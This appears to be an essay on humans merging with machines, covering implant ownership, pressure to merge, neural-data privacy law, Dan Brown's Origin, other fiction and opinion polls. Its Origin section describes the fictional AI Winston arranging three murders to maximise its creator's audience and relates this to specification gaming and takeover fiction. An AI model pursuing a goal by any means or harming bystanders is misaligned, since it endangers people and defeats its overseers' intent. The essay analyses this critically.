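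### Who would own the machines

Torres asks who would own the computers that ran digital minds. Ownership may be a more serious problem than the price of merging, because a merged person would continue to depend on the owner.

Merging with machines could leave people dependent on the companies that make them, and some people with implants have already experienced a mild version of this. Second Sight sold the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people crude vision. More than 350 people had received the company's implants when it ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting them. When a device failed, its owner often could not find anyone to repair it. Some users lost their artificial vision, and others still had electronics in their eyes that might complicate a medical scan.

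An uploaded person would depend for everything on the owner of the hardware they ran on. Evicted tenants still have their bodies and can look for another home, but an upload whose host shut down would stop thinking and could not object unless someone restarted it. An owner could also keep an upload running against its will. Truthdig raises the possibility of autocrats torturing digital people forever, since software doesn't age.

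Laws could reduce these dangers, for example by requiring hosts to keep backups with another company or by letting uploads move whenever they liked. Banks already hold other people's money under rules that limit what they can do with it. But bank customers can complain, vote and go to court, which uploads could do only if the law counted them as persons.

### Whether anyone could refuse

Fukuyama asks, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" Dean Ball, who favors merging, had the same worry about people who opt out. Torres quotes Kurzweil as saying, more bluntly, that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

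Students already face a weak form of this pressure. One undergraduate told Torres that nearly everyone in his group of premedical students used AI for most of their coursework, because it left them more time for internships. A student who did the work without AI might learn more but would have less time for the experience medical schools look for. Torres also asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. That doesn't show how many students cheated, since many of them could have been thinking of the same classmate. But students who think everyone else is cheating feel the pressure even if they are wrong.

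How much harm the pressure to merge does depends on what merging is used for. If one job applicant gets an implant, that person might beat the others, but if every applicant gets one, they all run its risks and the same number of people get jobs. Merging to recover lost speech or to understand a difficult proof is useful whatever other people do. Most real devices would probably offer both kinds of benefit, so a ban would also deprive people of the kind that doesn't depend on beating others.

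This kind of pressure can work without any single large decision. When Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis about his fears, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Fukuyama and Torres think this gradual adjustment is the danger. Fukuyama expects people to "nibble" at attractive offers, each of them reasonable, without noticing the moral harm. Gradual change gives people time to see what is going wrong, but that helps only if they can still turn back.

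If individuals can't realistically refuse, a whole society might have to refuse for them. Joy called this "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by an international treaty in 1972. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. Merger would be harder to hide, since it would need hospitals, patients and customers, but it would also be harder to give up. Armies had little use for biological weapons, whereas the people with brain implants today have severe disabilities and want the implants. Joy conceded that technologies with commercial uses would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, and that checking that people had given them up would intrude on their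 privacy.

### Who could read a merged mind

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, calls what a person thinks and feels "your last space of true privacy" and warns that governments and companies may soon look into it at will. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) reports her argument alongside the plans of companies that make brain-computer interfaces. Matt Angle, who runs one of these companies, Paradromics, expects implants eventually to detect what people want before they know it themselves. If a user was hungry, the device would already have detected which food they wanted and might order it. Angle presents this as a convenience, but a company with that information could also sell it to advertisers.

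Farahany pays particular attention to the workplace. An interface that helped someone type faster could also record when their mind wandered, and if it could send signals to the brain as well as read them, it could nudge the person back to the task. She doubts the public would tolerate employers punishing people for what their brains reveal. But workers already put up with other kinds of tracking, and an employer could present this one as a way to improve productivity.

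Most of this is still speculative. Forlini counts about 26 people with Neuralink's implant and 15 with one from its rival Synchron, and neither device is on the US market. But in 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford showed that the worry has some basis. Their four participants had severe paralysis and electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. A computer decoded sentences that the participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. It also picked up some numbers when they counted shapes in their heads, though nobody had asked them to imagine speaking. The team then programmed the decoder to stay off until the user thought of a password, which it recognized more than 98% of the time. Engineers can therefore protect private thoughts, but a company that profits from the data has less reason to do so.

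Headsets that read electrical activity through the scalp are already on sale, though their signals are much cruder than those from brain implants. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain, examined the policies of 30 companies that sold such consumer devices. It found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data, with no meaningful limits on that access.

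Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Its 2021 amendment requires technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect "brain activity, as well as the information that comes from it". Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset that records brain activity from the American company Emotiv. Under the free license, the company stored his brain data in its cloud, and he couldn't export the recordings without paying. He sued, and Emotiv argued that it had made the data anonymous and that he had accepted its terms. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court held that using a person's brain data for research requires specific consent, which accepting general terms does not provide. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

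American states have mostly added neural data to existing privacy laws. Colorado acted first, in April 2024, and requires companies to get consent before they process such data. But its law covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it might not cover a company that used brain signals to guess a customer's mood. Colorado's privacy act also excludes people acting as employees, and Farahany sees much of the danger in the workplace. California's law, signed that September, covers employees and applies whether or not companies use the data to identify someone. However, it generally lets companies collect neural data unless people tell them to limit its use. It also excludes anything a company infers from other information, such as a person's typing speed. Montana and Connecticut passed laws in 2025 that rely on consent.

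Consent is weak protection at work, since someone who needs the job may not feel free to say no. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. It also advises against any nonmedical use on children, whose brains are still developing. It asks for explicit consent and full transparency, but it doesn't bind governments.

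Privacy laws also do little about signals that travel into the brain. An employer could use such signals to nudge a worker toward different thoughts without keeping any data. Chile's amendment goes further than the American laws because it protects mental integrity as well as information.

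## Dan Brown's Origin and its forecast of a merged species

Far more people have probably met the idea of merger in a thriller than in anything by Kurzweil or his critics. Dan Brown, the American novelist best known for *The Da Vinci Code*, built *Origin* (2017) around a computer forecast that technology will absorb humanity within decades. The first printing was 2 million copies, with editions planned in 42 languages, so Brown had to explain the idea to a huge audience that had mostly come for a murder mystery. (Spoilers follow, including who was behind the murders.)

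### A lecture interrupted by a murder

The forecast comes from Edmond Kirsch, a billionaire computer scientist and militant atheist whose predictions often come true. He says he can answer two questions from the title of a painting by Paul Gauguin: where do we come from, and where are we going? He first shares his answers with a bishop, a rabbi and an imam, who are horrified. Soon afterward he starts to present them at the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, but a retired admiral shoots him dead before he can reveal them.

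Kirsch's former teacher Robert Langdon, the Harvard professor who is the hero of Brown's series, spends the night hunting for the password to a recording of Kirsch's presentation. Ambra Vidal, the museum's director, goes with him, as does Winston, an AI Kirsch built that talks to Langdon through a headset and later a phone. They find the password in a poem by William Blake and broadcast the recording from a supercomputing center in Barcelona.

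Queen Mary University of London's *Out of the comfort zone* (2018) describes the presentation as an expanded TED Talk and suggests that Elon Musk inspired Kirsch. The format suits readers who are new to the subject. Kirsch explains each step with pictures and everyday comparisons, while Langdon and Vidal watch from a couch and have the doubts a reader might have. Readers see humanity disappear from a graph and have to wonder what replaced it before Kirsch names it.

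### Where people come from

Kirsch starts with a real experiment. In the early 1950s, Stanley Miller and Harold Urey passed sparks through a mixture of gases and water vapor, meant to resemble the early Earth's atmosphere, and obtained amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In the novel, Kirsch calls this a failure because it produced nothing alive. The philosopher Wim van Binsbergen, in *An unexpected science-fiction masterpiece*, remembers learning about the experiment as a boy, when scientists' reaction was closer to elation. Kirsch is right that Miller's former students retested his old vials after he died in 2007 and found many more amino acids than Miller had. He also says they found nucleobases, which are building blocks of RNA, but their 2008 paper reported only amino acids and related compounds called amines.

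Kirsch thinks the experiment mainly lacked time, so he simulates the same ingredients on a quantum computer called E-Wave and runs the model forward, but no life appears. He then adds an idea from Jeremy England, a physicist at MIT, that matter tends to organize itself in ways that spread energy. When Kirsch programs the simulation to do this by any means available, it produces longer and longer molecules and, after about a million simulated years, DNA. He explains that living things copy themselves because a forest spreads more of the sun's energy than a single tree. He concludes in the novel that people are "the inevitable result of entropy", the physicist's measure of disorder, and that life needed no creator.

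England is a real person, and his published theory is more modest. In 2013 he worked out the least entropy that something must produce to copy itself. If it copies itself at a rate g and decays at a rate δ, each copying must raise the total entropy, in suitable units, by at least ln(g/δ). For something that copies itself a million times faster than it decays, that comes to about 14. This minimum applies to everything that copies itself, but a chemist can't use it to predict which molecules will start copying themselves, or when. England has also suggested that an outside source of energy can push matter into arrangements that absorb and release more of it. Kirsch goes well beyond this by telling his simulation to seek such arrangements, which builds part of the answer into the instructions.

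England was displeased to appear in the book. *From Decline of the West to Dawn of Day* (Zwart, 2020) quotes a statement from England's website that he had no part in creating the novel and did not consent to the use of his name. In an October 2017 article for *The Wall Street Journal*, *Dan Brown Can't Cite Me to Disprove God*, England declined to criticize the fictional theory because Brown described it so vaguely. "There's no real science in the book to argue over," he wrote (England, 2017).

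England objected more to his fictional counterpart's indifference to religion. The character leaves the spiritual implications of his work to clerics and philosophers, whereas England studies the Hebrew Bible and lives by it. He argued that science models the parts of the world people can measure and predict, that seeing God's hand in events starts with a decision about how to look at the world, and that physics could not overturn that decision.

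England's objection is a good answer to Kirsch, who thinks his discovery will end religion. The discovery wouldn't even contradict the official teaching of the Church he most dislikes, since Catholics need not read Genesis as history or science, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) pointed out. But the objection concerns only the first half of the lecture, not whether people will merge with machines.

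### Where people are going

Kirsch admits that even E-Wave can't run his model from the first DNA to the present day and beyond, so he answers the second question with a method from animation called "tweening", in which an artist draws a few key frames and a computer fills in the ones between. His key frames are the genomes of chimpanzees, Neanderthals and other relatives of modern humans. E-Wave fills in how brain size and mental abilities changed from one to the next. It then adds a model of today's world, including its medicine, pollution and culture, and continues the pattern into the future, which Kirsch compares to his audience hearing "two, four, six, eight" and replying "ten".

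E-Wave draws the result as a timeline on which each dominant form of life is a bubble that thickens as its influence grows. A blue bubble for *Homo sapiens* appears about 65,000 years ago and nearly fills the screen by the year 2000, when a tiny black bubble is visible above it. The black bubble takes up more than a quarter of the screen by the present day and has swallowed the blue one entirely by 2050. Kirsch at first lets this look like extinction, then explains that the new form of life does not quite erase humans but "absorbs us."

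Edmond Kirsch, the novel's futurist, gives two different dates without noticing. His graph shows the merging of humans and technology ending in 2050, but he also says that the human race as we know it won't be here in fifty years. If he is speaking in 2017, that would be about 2067, 17 years later than the graph's date.

Kirsch calls the newcomer in his forecast the "Technium" and means all of technology, from fax machines to spaceships, although the philosopher Bert Olivier, writing for Thought Leader, identifies it as artificial intelligence. Kirsch decides that the Technium is too varied to be a species and must be a seventh kingdom of life. Brown openly takes this vocabulary from Kevin Kelly, whose TED Talk Langdon remembers. Brown added the simulation and its date himself.

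Then Kirsch zooms in, and the black bubble turns out to be purple, as if black and blue had blended. He explains this as "obligate endosymbiosis", in which two species that can't survive apart become one. He shows people clutching phones and a child in a crib with a tablet as evidence that the merger has begun. People are already putting chips in their brains, he says, and within fifty years the devices they now carry or wear will be inside them.

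The comparison with biology is less reassuring than Kirsch makes it sound. In endosymbiosis, one partner lives inside the other and usually loses its independence, as mitochondria did. Kirsch never says whether humans or technology would be the host. His examples involve technology inside people, but his graph shows people inside technology, which would put them in the position of the mitochondria.

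Kirsch nevertheless presents the union as good news and ends his lecture with a sort of prayer. In the version that readers have copied onto Goodreads' *Origin Quotes*, he begins "May our philosophies keep pace with our technologies", asks that compassion keep pace with power, and hopes that love will drive change instead of fear. Nine more chapters and an epilogue follow the lecture, and they are much less hopeful. Zwart, who quotes the prayer's first line in two slightly different forms, still calls it the last word of the novel. The three clerics never heard the prayer because, according to SuperSummary's *Chapter 82-Epilogue*, Kirsch had shown them only the part in which another species wipes humans out.

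### Whether such a simulation could support the forecast

Brown begins the novel with a note that its art, architecture, locations, science and religious organizations are real. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center is real and housed its MareNostrum supercomputer in a former chapel, but Brown invented E-Wave. Its name recalls D-Wave, a company that makes quantum computers.

No known computer could carry out the first simulation atom by atom. Chemists who model individual atoms usually advance time by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step, because atoms vibrate so quickly. A million years is about 3 × 10¹³ seconds, so the simulation would need about 3 × 10²⁸ steps. At a billion steps per second, it would take about a trillion years. Quantum computers may become very good at modeling molecules, but Dominic Berry and colleagues showed in 2007 that no general method can keep their work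 from growing at least in proportion to the time being simulated. Kirsch would have to simplify the chemistry drastically, and whether DNA appeared might then depend on what he left out.

The forecast has a deeper problem. Tweening works because the artist has drawn the frame at each end, but nobody has a frame from 2050. Kirsch's number series shows what can go wrong. The formula

2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

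gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four terms whatever value c has, because one of the brackets is always zero. The fifth term is 10 + 24c, so it is 10 if c is 0 and 34 if c is 1. The data can't choose between them. People reply "ten" because they assume that the simplest rule is the right one, which is often sensible but isn't something they learned from the numbers.

Kirsch's key frames are also poor. He claims to have genomes for nearly a dozen steps between chimpanzees and modern humans. But chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and the Paleo-Eskimos on his list were modern humans. Nobody has recovered a genome from *Australopithecus* or *Homo habilis*, whose remains are far too old for DNA to have survived.

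The result depends even more on how Kirsch draws the graph. Humans first appear on it when they invent the bow and arrow, so the graph counts a weapon as human influence, but after 2000 it counts new technology as the influence of a rival. If it counted phones the way it counts bows, the blue bubble would keep growing and there would be no new kingdom. If it instead counted all tools as the rival's influence, the black bubble would be more than two million years older than *Homo sapiens*, because earlier species made stone tools. Kirsch says he got the same result every time he changed the settings, but rerunning the model can't reveal a mistake in how he sorted the data.

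The date is just as sensitive to assumptions. If the black bubble's share of the screen follows an S-curve and reached 25% in 2017, the year it reaches 99% depends on its size in 2000. Kirsch says only that it looked tiny then, so the table shows the result for three possible starting sizes.

| Share of the screen in 2000 | Year it reaches 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2034 |
| 1% | 2045 |
| 5% | 2069 |

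All three starting shares would look small on a screen, but their outcomes are 35 years apart. Kirsch also never explains how he combined population, place in the food chain and "overall influence" into one number, so nobody could measure the starting share more precisely.

Langdon thinks of some of this himself. He is angry at first that Kirsch would frighten the world with a computer model in which "a thousand things could be wrong", but the slide show of people with their phones seems to impress him more. The slide show is better evidence than the simulation, although it shows only that people depend on technology, not that they will become one species with it.

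### What Winston did

The day after the broadcast, Langdon works out that Winston arranged Kirsch's murder. Kirsch had told Winston to get the presentation the largest possible audience and, according to SuperSummary, set no limits on how. Winston predicted that a martyr would attract more attention than a living lecturer. It posed as a leader of a breakaway Catholic sect, hired the admiral, added him to the guest list and fed rumors to a conspiracy website. It also had the rabbi and the imam killed because they were considering announcing the discovery first to discredit it. More than 200 million people were following the story by the time the recording was broadcast.

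AI researchers call a milder version of this "specification gaming", in which a system achieves the goal it was given in a way its designers didn't want. In 2016, the year before *Origin* came out, OpenAI described a program that it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race. Van Binsbergen sees Winston's actions similarly, as a very successful attempt to maximize the attention its master gets rather than as malice.

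When Langdon is dismayed by the murder, Winston answers that Langdon's own faith rests on God's sacrifice of a son. Langdon later tells Winston that Kirsch should have added one line to its program, "Thou shalt not kill!" That line might have saved three lives, but Winston could still have framed an innocent church or had Kirsch shot in the leg, because a list of forbidden acts covers only the ones its author thought of. Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that are unsure what people want would have worked better, since Winston would have had a reason to ask Kirsch before hiring an assassin.

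Kirsch might have agreed to his own murder, though. He had pancreatic cancer and only days to live, and Winston tells Langdon that Kirsch was prepared to kill himself if necessary. Winston may have understood its maker very well. But the rabbi and the imam had agreed to nothing, and their deaths show a danger that better understanding wouldn't remove. A machine could know exactly what its owner wants and still harm everyone else if it considers only the owner's wishes. Kirsch's purple bubble shows people and technology blending, but not whose wishes the combination would serve.

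Winston also gives a better picture of merging than the lecture does. Langdon wears a headset rather than an implant, but it conducts sound through the bones of his skull, so Winston's voice seems to come from inside his head. Within hours, he and Vidal can hardly travel, hide or search for the password without Winston. "We're in your hands, Winston," one of them says. They don't realize that Winston, which they are using to release the recording, is also using them to release it.

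Zwart reads this as a reversal in which the servant becomes the master, and concludes that the conflict in *Origin* is between humanity and technology rather than between science and religion. The first part seems right, but Winston never acts for itself. It works for Kirsch even after his death, then deletes itself at one o'clock the next afternoon, as he had programmed it to. Its victims suffer because one man used a very capable machine to pursue his ambition, so the conflict is also between people who have such machines and people who don't.

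### How readers and critics received it

*Origin* spent 23 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Nearly 370,000 Goodreads users have rated it, giving it an average of 3.90 out of 5. Critics were divided. *The New York Times* praised its attention to "serious ideas" and its geeky humor, while *The Washington Post* called its themes and style "worn-out". *USA Today* gave it two and a half stars out of four. *The Daily Telegraph* gave it three out of five and said Brown was good at communicating ideas but "lousy" at telling stories. One of two reviews in *The Guardian* found it fun "in its own galumphing way".

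Some academics took the novel more seriously than the reviewers did. Van Binsbergen, who had disliked most of Brown's earlier books, called it a masterpiece of science fiction, but he found the main characters flat and regretted that Brown had overlooked Teilhard de Chardin, who had already argued that life could emerge from matter through natural laws alone. Olivier also recommended the book, though he thought its forecast would not surprise readers of Kurzweil, Kelly or the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Oxford mathematician John Lennox discussed *Origin* in a 2020 book about AI and the future of humanity. Mind Matters' *In Dan Brown’s AI Hype Novel, the Hero Stumbles Onto God* (2020) reports his view that much of the excitement about AI rests on false assumptions.

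Religious critics were calmer than they had been about *The Da Vinci Code*. Bill Donohue, president of the Catholic League, gave Brown "a pass" because this time Brown did not claim to be mixing fact with fiction. Donohue seems to have missed the novel's opening note. *Dan Brown's Origin*, a review on Patheos, mentions the note and says that *The Da Vinci Code* made a similar promise but contained more than 150 errors.

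Brown doesn't share Kirsch's hostility to religion. He told an interviewer for Open's *Science, religion and the future of species* that he disliked dogma and had grown up with a mathematician father and a mother who encouraged him to question religion. He had already called science and religion "partners" that tell the same story in different languages, and he gave almost the same words to a character in *Origin*. The biologist Jerry Coyne objected in Why Evolution Is True's *Dan Brown the accommodationist* (2015) that religion has never answered any question about what is real.

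In interviews about AI, Brown sounded more like his futurist. At the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2017, he predicted that people would become "enormously interconnected" over the next decade and start to find spiritual experiences through one another. GeekWire reported that he expected AI to help form a "global consciousness" that would take the place of God. This is close to Teilhard's layer of thought, except that Teilhard expected that layer to lead to God. Brown's decade ends in 2027. People have become more connected, but his prediction is hard to check because he didn't say how anyone would recognize a global consciousness.

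### Minds and machines in The Secret of Secrets

Brown's next novel, *The Secret of Secrets*, came out in September 2025 and spent its first 17 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. This paragraph and the next give away its ending too. Kirsch assumed that a good enough computer could have a mind, but Katherine Solomon, the scientist at the center of the new book, believes that consciousness is not confined to the brain and may continue after death. If she were right, copying a brain into a computer might not capture the mind at all.

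The machines this time are brain implants. A secret CIA project beneath Prague has used designs stolen from Solomon's student work to develop artificial neurons that can link a human brain completely to a machine. The project puts people with epilepsy into near-death states, hoping to spy through minds that have left their bodies, while operators monitor and control what the patients experience. That part is fantasy, but the position of one patient, Sasha Vesna, is more realistic. She received her implant as a treatment for severe seizures. At the end of the novel, the American ambassador proposes that she return to the project that abused her, on condition that its staff treat her humanely. Sasha still relies on the project for treatment, and her implant may contain a switch that could kill her. She agrees to return, partly because she has always wanted to see America.

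## Merger in other fiction, and what the public thinks of it

Writers imagined linking brains to computers long before Dan Brown did. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) named Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962) as the earliest story he knew in which such a link amplifies intelligence. In Vinge's own "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first experimental subject is a chimpanzee. Later novels, films and games portray the effects of merging on people in conflicting ways. A name for the device that Elon Musk wanted to build came from one series of novels. It is much less clear whether fiction has changed what the general public thinks of merging.

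### What seven stories claim

In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few hundred people travel into the future inside bubbles where time stands still. They come out to find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century. The last to leave remember machines rapidly raising human intelligence, so some survivors think humanity became something greater, while others think somebody killed it. Vinge never settles the matter. He claims that people left behind might be unable to tell a successful merger from an extinction, so anyone who hopes to see how merging turns out for others before trying it might not be able to.

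The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, force other species to join them. They put machinery into each captive's body and connect the captive's mind to a collective that ignores individual wishes. The collective is extremely powerful, but no individuals remain to benefit from it. In a later series, *Star Trek: Voyager*, the crew disconnects Seven of Nine, whom the Borg took as a child, from the collective, and she demands to go back. Neither a merged person's satisfaction nor an outsider's horror is therefore good evidence of whether merging was good for that person.

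*Ghost in the Shell*, a Japanese comic that Mamoru Oshii filmed in 1995, suggests more gently that people can survive a merger, but only if they accept that it will change who they are. Motoko Kusanagi, the main character, has a human brain in an artificial body. A program that has become conscious asks to merge with her, because it can copy itself but can't have offspring that differ from it. She wants a guarantee that she will still be herself, and it tells her there isn't one. She agrees anyway and wakes in a new body, no longer quite herself or the program.

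Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, suggest that people may not need to merge with machines. Vastly superior machines called Minds run the Culture's ships and habitats, while humans live for centuries without money or compulsory work. Humans could alter themselves to become much more like the Minds, but few bother. Musk would probably call them pets, but they can leave whenever they like, and the Minds seem to enjoy their company. The arrangement depends entirely on the Minds' goodwill, which Banks could assume because he was writing fiction.

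Charles Stross is less hopeful in *Accelerando* (2005). Early in the novel, a thief steals the computerized glasses that hold much of Manfred Macx's memory, and Macx can hardly remember who he is. He has already merged with his machines, as Otto did with his notebook. The merger keeps him ahead for a while, but automated companies later develop an economy too fast and complex for humans. Even enhanced people can't take part unless they rewrite their minds so thoroughly that little of them is left. Machines dismantle the inner planets to build more computers, and the remaining humans flee. Vinge lists the book as an example of a "soft takeoff", in which the Singularity takes years.

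The video game *Mass Effect 3* (2012) presents merger as a way to end war. An ancient machine intelligence tells the hero, Shepard, that living beings and the machines they build will always fight. In one ending, Shepard dies to release energy that blends all organic and machine life in the galaxy. Altman argued similarly in 2017 that merging would replace two rival species with one team. But earlier in the game, players can broker peace between a species and the machines it built, which contradicts the claim that war is inevitable. Merger also might not end war, since humans share a biology and still fight one another. Shepard also makes the choice for trillions of beings without asking them.

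The television series *Black Mirror* has treated uploading as both heaven and hell. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, contrast three of its episodes. In "San Junipero", two dead lovers reunite in a simulated world. In "White Christmas", a man imprisons uploaded minds as servants, and in "Black Museum", an uploaded mind is repeatedly electrocuted. The technology is much the same in all three, so the outcome depends mostly on who controls the computer.

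### From Banks's neural lace to Neuralink

In the Culture novels, a neural lace is a fine mesh that grows through a person's brain and connects it to machines. People usually get one when they are young, which resembles Vinge's suggestion that electrodes should be in place while the brain is forming.

Musk used Banks's term "neural lace" at the 2016 conference where he warned that people could become like house cats. He told the audience he didn't know of any company working on one, according to Nautilus' *Will this neural lace brain implant help us compete with AI?*, and he then cofounded Neuralink to develop one. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk wants to harness brainpower to ‘fix’ spinal injuries* says he borrowed the term from Banks. He knew the novels by then, since his rocket company, SpaceX, had already named two of its floating landing platforms after Culture ships.

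The idea is harder to trace than the name, because scientists had experimented with brain-computer interfaces for decades before Musk took an interest. Musk also gave the lace a different purpose. Nautilus describes it as making people more competitive with AI, but nobody in the Culture could compete with a Mind by using one. Banks's characters have already stopped trying to keep up with the Minds, and use the lace to communicate and as insurance against death. In *Surface Detail* (2010), for example, a lace records a murdered woman's mind so that a Culture ship can give her a new body.

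Like Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman admire the series, according to *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026). All four have put money into some kind of brain-computer interface. Altman cofounded Merge Labs, Bezos's investment firm backed Synchron, and Zuckerberg's company spent several years researching a headset for typing by thought. But very rich people who like technology invest in a great deal of it, so they might have done the same without reading Banks. They have also ignored much of his politics. The Culture has no companies, so nobody in it depends on a manufacturer to keep a brain interface working.

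### Four hopes and four fears

Stories about merging draw on older hopes and fears about intelligent machines. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) examined 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The table adds examples from the seven stories.

| Hope | Parallel fear | Examples |
|---|---|---|
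| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | "San Junipero" has the hope and the Borg the fear. *Ghost in the Shell* has some of both. |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The Culture has the hope and *Accelerando* the fear. |
| Gratification: AI fulfills people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another | The Culture has the hope. None of the seven is mainly about the fear. |
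| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | The jailer in "White Christmas" has the power. *Mass Effect 3* has machines that attack their makers. |

*Marooned in Realtime* doesn't fit anywhere, because readers never learn what happened to humanity.

Cave and Dihal think control links each hope to its fear. A machine that does all the work benefits people while they control it but threatens them once they don't. The Culture is an exception, since its humans have ease and gratification without controlling the Minds. The idea of control is also harder to apply to merger. People can lose control of a robot, but when Kusanagi joins with the program, it isn't obvious who would be losing control to whom.

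Merger stories also turn the fear of alienation into its opposite, a fear of too much closeness. Cave and Dihal describe people who no longer need one another because machines satisfy them, whereas the Borg can never get away from one another. Émile Torres's warning about a "hive mind" expresses the same fear of closeness, which Cave and Dihal's four pairs of hopes and fears don't really cover.

*Scary Robots* (2019) surveyed people in Britain about these eight ideas. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, drew more excitement than concern. Kurzweil promotes merger by promising both. However, the respondents were judging claims about AI, and someone may want AI to extend their life without wanting to become partly AI.

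### What people say about brain implants

The most detailed American survey on implants for healthy people is now five years old. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021 and published the results in March 2022 as *AI and Human Enhancement*. Asked about widespread use of brain chips "to more quickly and accurately process information", 56% said it would be a bad idea for society, 13% said it would be a good idea, and 31% weren't sure. Asked about themselves, 78% didn't want such an implant and 20% did.

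At least 7% of the respondents must therefore have wanted an implant without calling its widespread use good for society. Perhaps some of them hoped for an advantage over other people, which would disappear if everyone had an implant. Majorities also shared two of the critics' main worries about merger. Six in ten thought most people would feel pressured to get an implant if implants became widespread, and 57% expected a wider gap between richer and poorer Americans.

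Support for brain implants depended heavily on their purpose. Most Americans evidently don't object to the implants as such, since 77% favored using them to help paralyzed people move and only 8% were opposed. Support fell to 64% for treating age-related mental decline, 32% for turning thoughts into text, and 25% for searching the internet by thought, which 42% opposed.

Concerns about safety explain part of their reluctance about enhancement. About eight in ten expected people to use the chips before anyone fully understood the effects on health, and 53% would find them more acceptable without surgery. British adults in *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* also worried most about surgery. Kurzweil's nanobots or Dean Ball's wearable devices might therefore meet less resistance, if they worked. But better surgery wouldn't answer the objection of the 63% of Pew's respondents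 who thought that enhancing the brain with chips "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross". Among highly religious people, 81% held this view, compared with half of the least religious.

Pew Research Center had asked a similar question in 2016, when about two-thirds didn't want an implant. The rise to 78% doesn't necessarily show growing resistance, because the wording changed. The 2016 question described a chip that gave healthy people "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". That was a larger benefit than the one in the later question, and it may have made the chip more attractive.

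Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*, reported a YouGov survey across 17 countries and territories that asked whether people would consider having a chip implanted in their brain. The share who would was 20% (25% of men and 15% of women), the same as the American figure. The match is partly a coincidence, because considering an implant is a smaller commitment than wanting one, and people who heard only about a chip could have had a medical use in mind.

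More recent polling shows that many people accept the first premise of the argument for merging to keep up with AI, which is that machines will become more intelligent than people. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) questioned 2,177 American citizens in February and March. It found that 19% thought a technology was already more intelligent than people, and another 46% thought this was very or somewhat likely to happen eventually. The published questions don't cover implants, so they can't show whether people who expect superior machines are more willing to merge with them. The answers do suggest that the public would trust health care providers more than technology companies to run such devices, since 74% trusted health care providers to use technology responsibly and 47% trusted technology companies to do so.

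All of these answers could change if implants became common. In 2021 only 5% of Americans had heard a lot about chips for improving the brain and 32% had heard a little, so most were reacting to a description they had just read. For *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* (2026), Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer asked people in Austria to explain their choices about several methods of enhancement. One person who rejected a method said they would probably use it if it became normal, "just so as not to be left behind". If many people feel that way, a large majority against implants could shrink quickly even if people did not come to see implants as a good thing.

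### Whether stories change people's minds

The evidence that fiction has shaped public opinion about merger is weak. Many people have seen films about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator*. But most of the research on merger compares people who like science fiction with people who don't, and can't show why their opinions differ.

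Science fiction fans do accept merger more readily. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave people a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. They replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer, until his body collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. In four studies with a total of 952 participants, interest in science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who condemned suicide were also more accepting of uploading, so unlike Massimo Pigliucci, they apparently didn't see it as suicide. The researchers varied some details of the story, including whether the scientist's body died, but not how much science fiction people had read or watched, so the studies don't show whether science fiction caused the approval.

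Grinschgl and colleagues found a similar pattern in two laboratory studies with 400 participants, many of them students. In one study, interest in science fiction had a correlation of 0.31 with accepting methods that require little effort from the user, such as drugs, gene editing and brain implants. This interest statistically accounts for about a tenth of the variation in acceptance. When participants explained why they would refuse such methods, they mentioned health and safety most often. They seldom mentioned fiction, although one person with privacy concerns quoted "Big Brother is watching you" from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

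Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 about "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system". Average support was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, leaning slightly toward opposition. Each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing was associated with 0.31 more support, after adjusting for age, religion and other differences. Someone who watched nearly every day would score almost a point higher than someone who rarely watched. Following science and technology news predicted support more strongly, so fiction may matter less than a general interest in technology.

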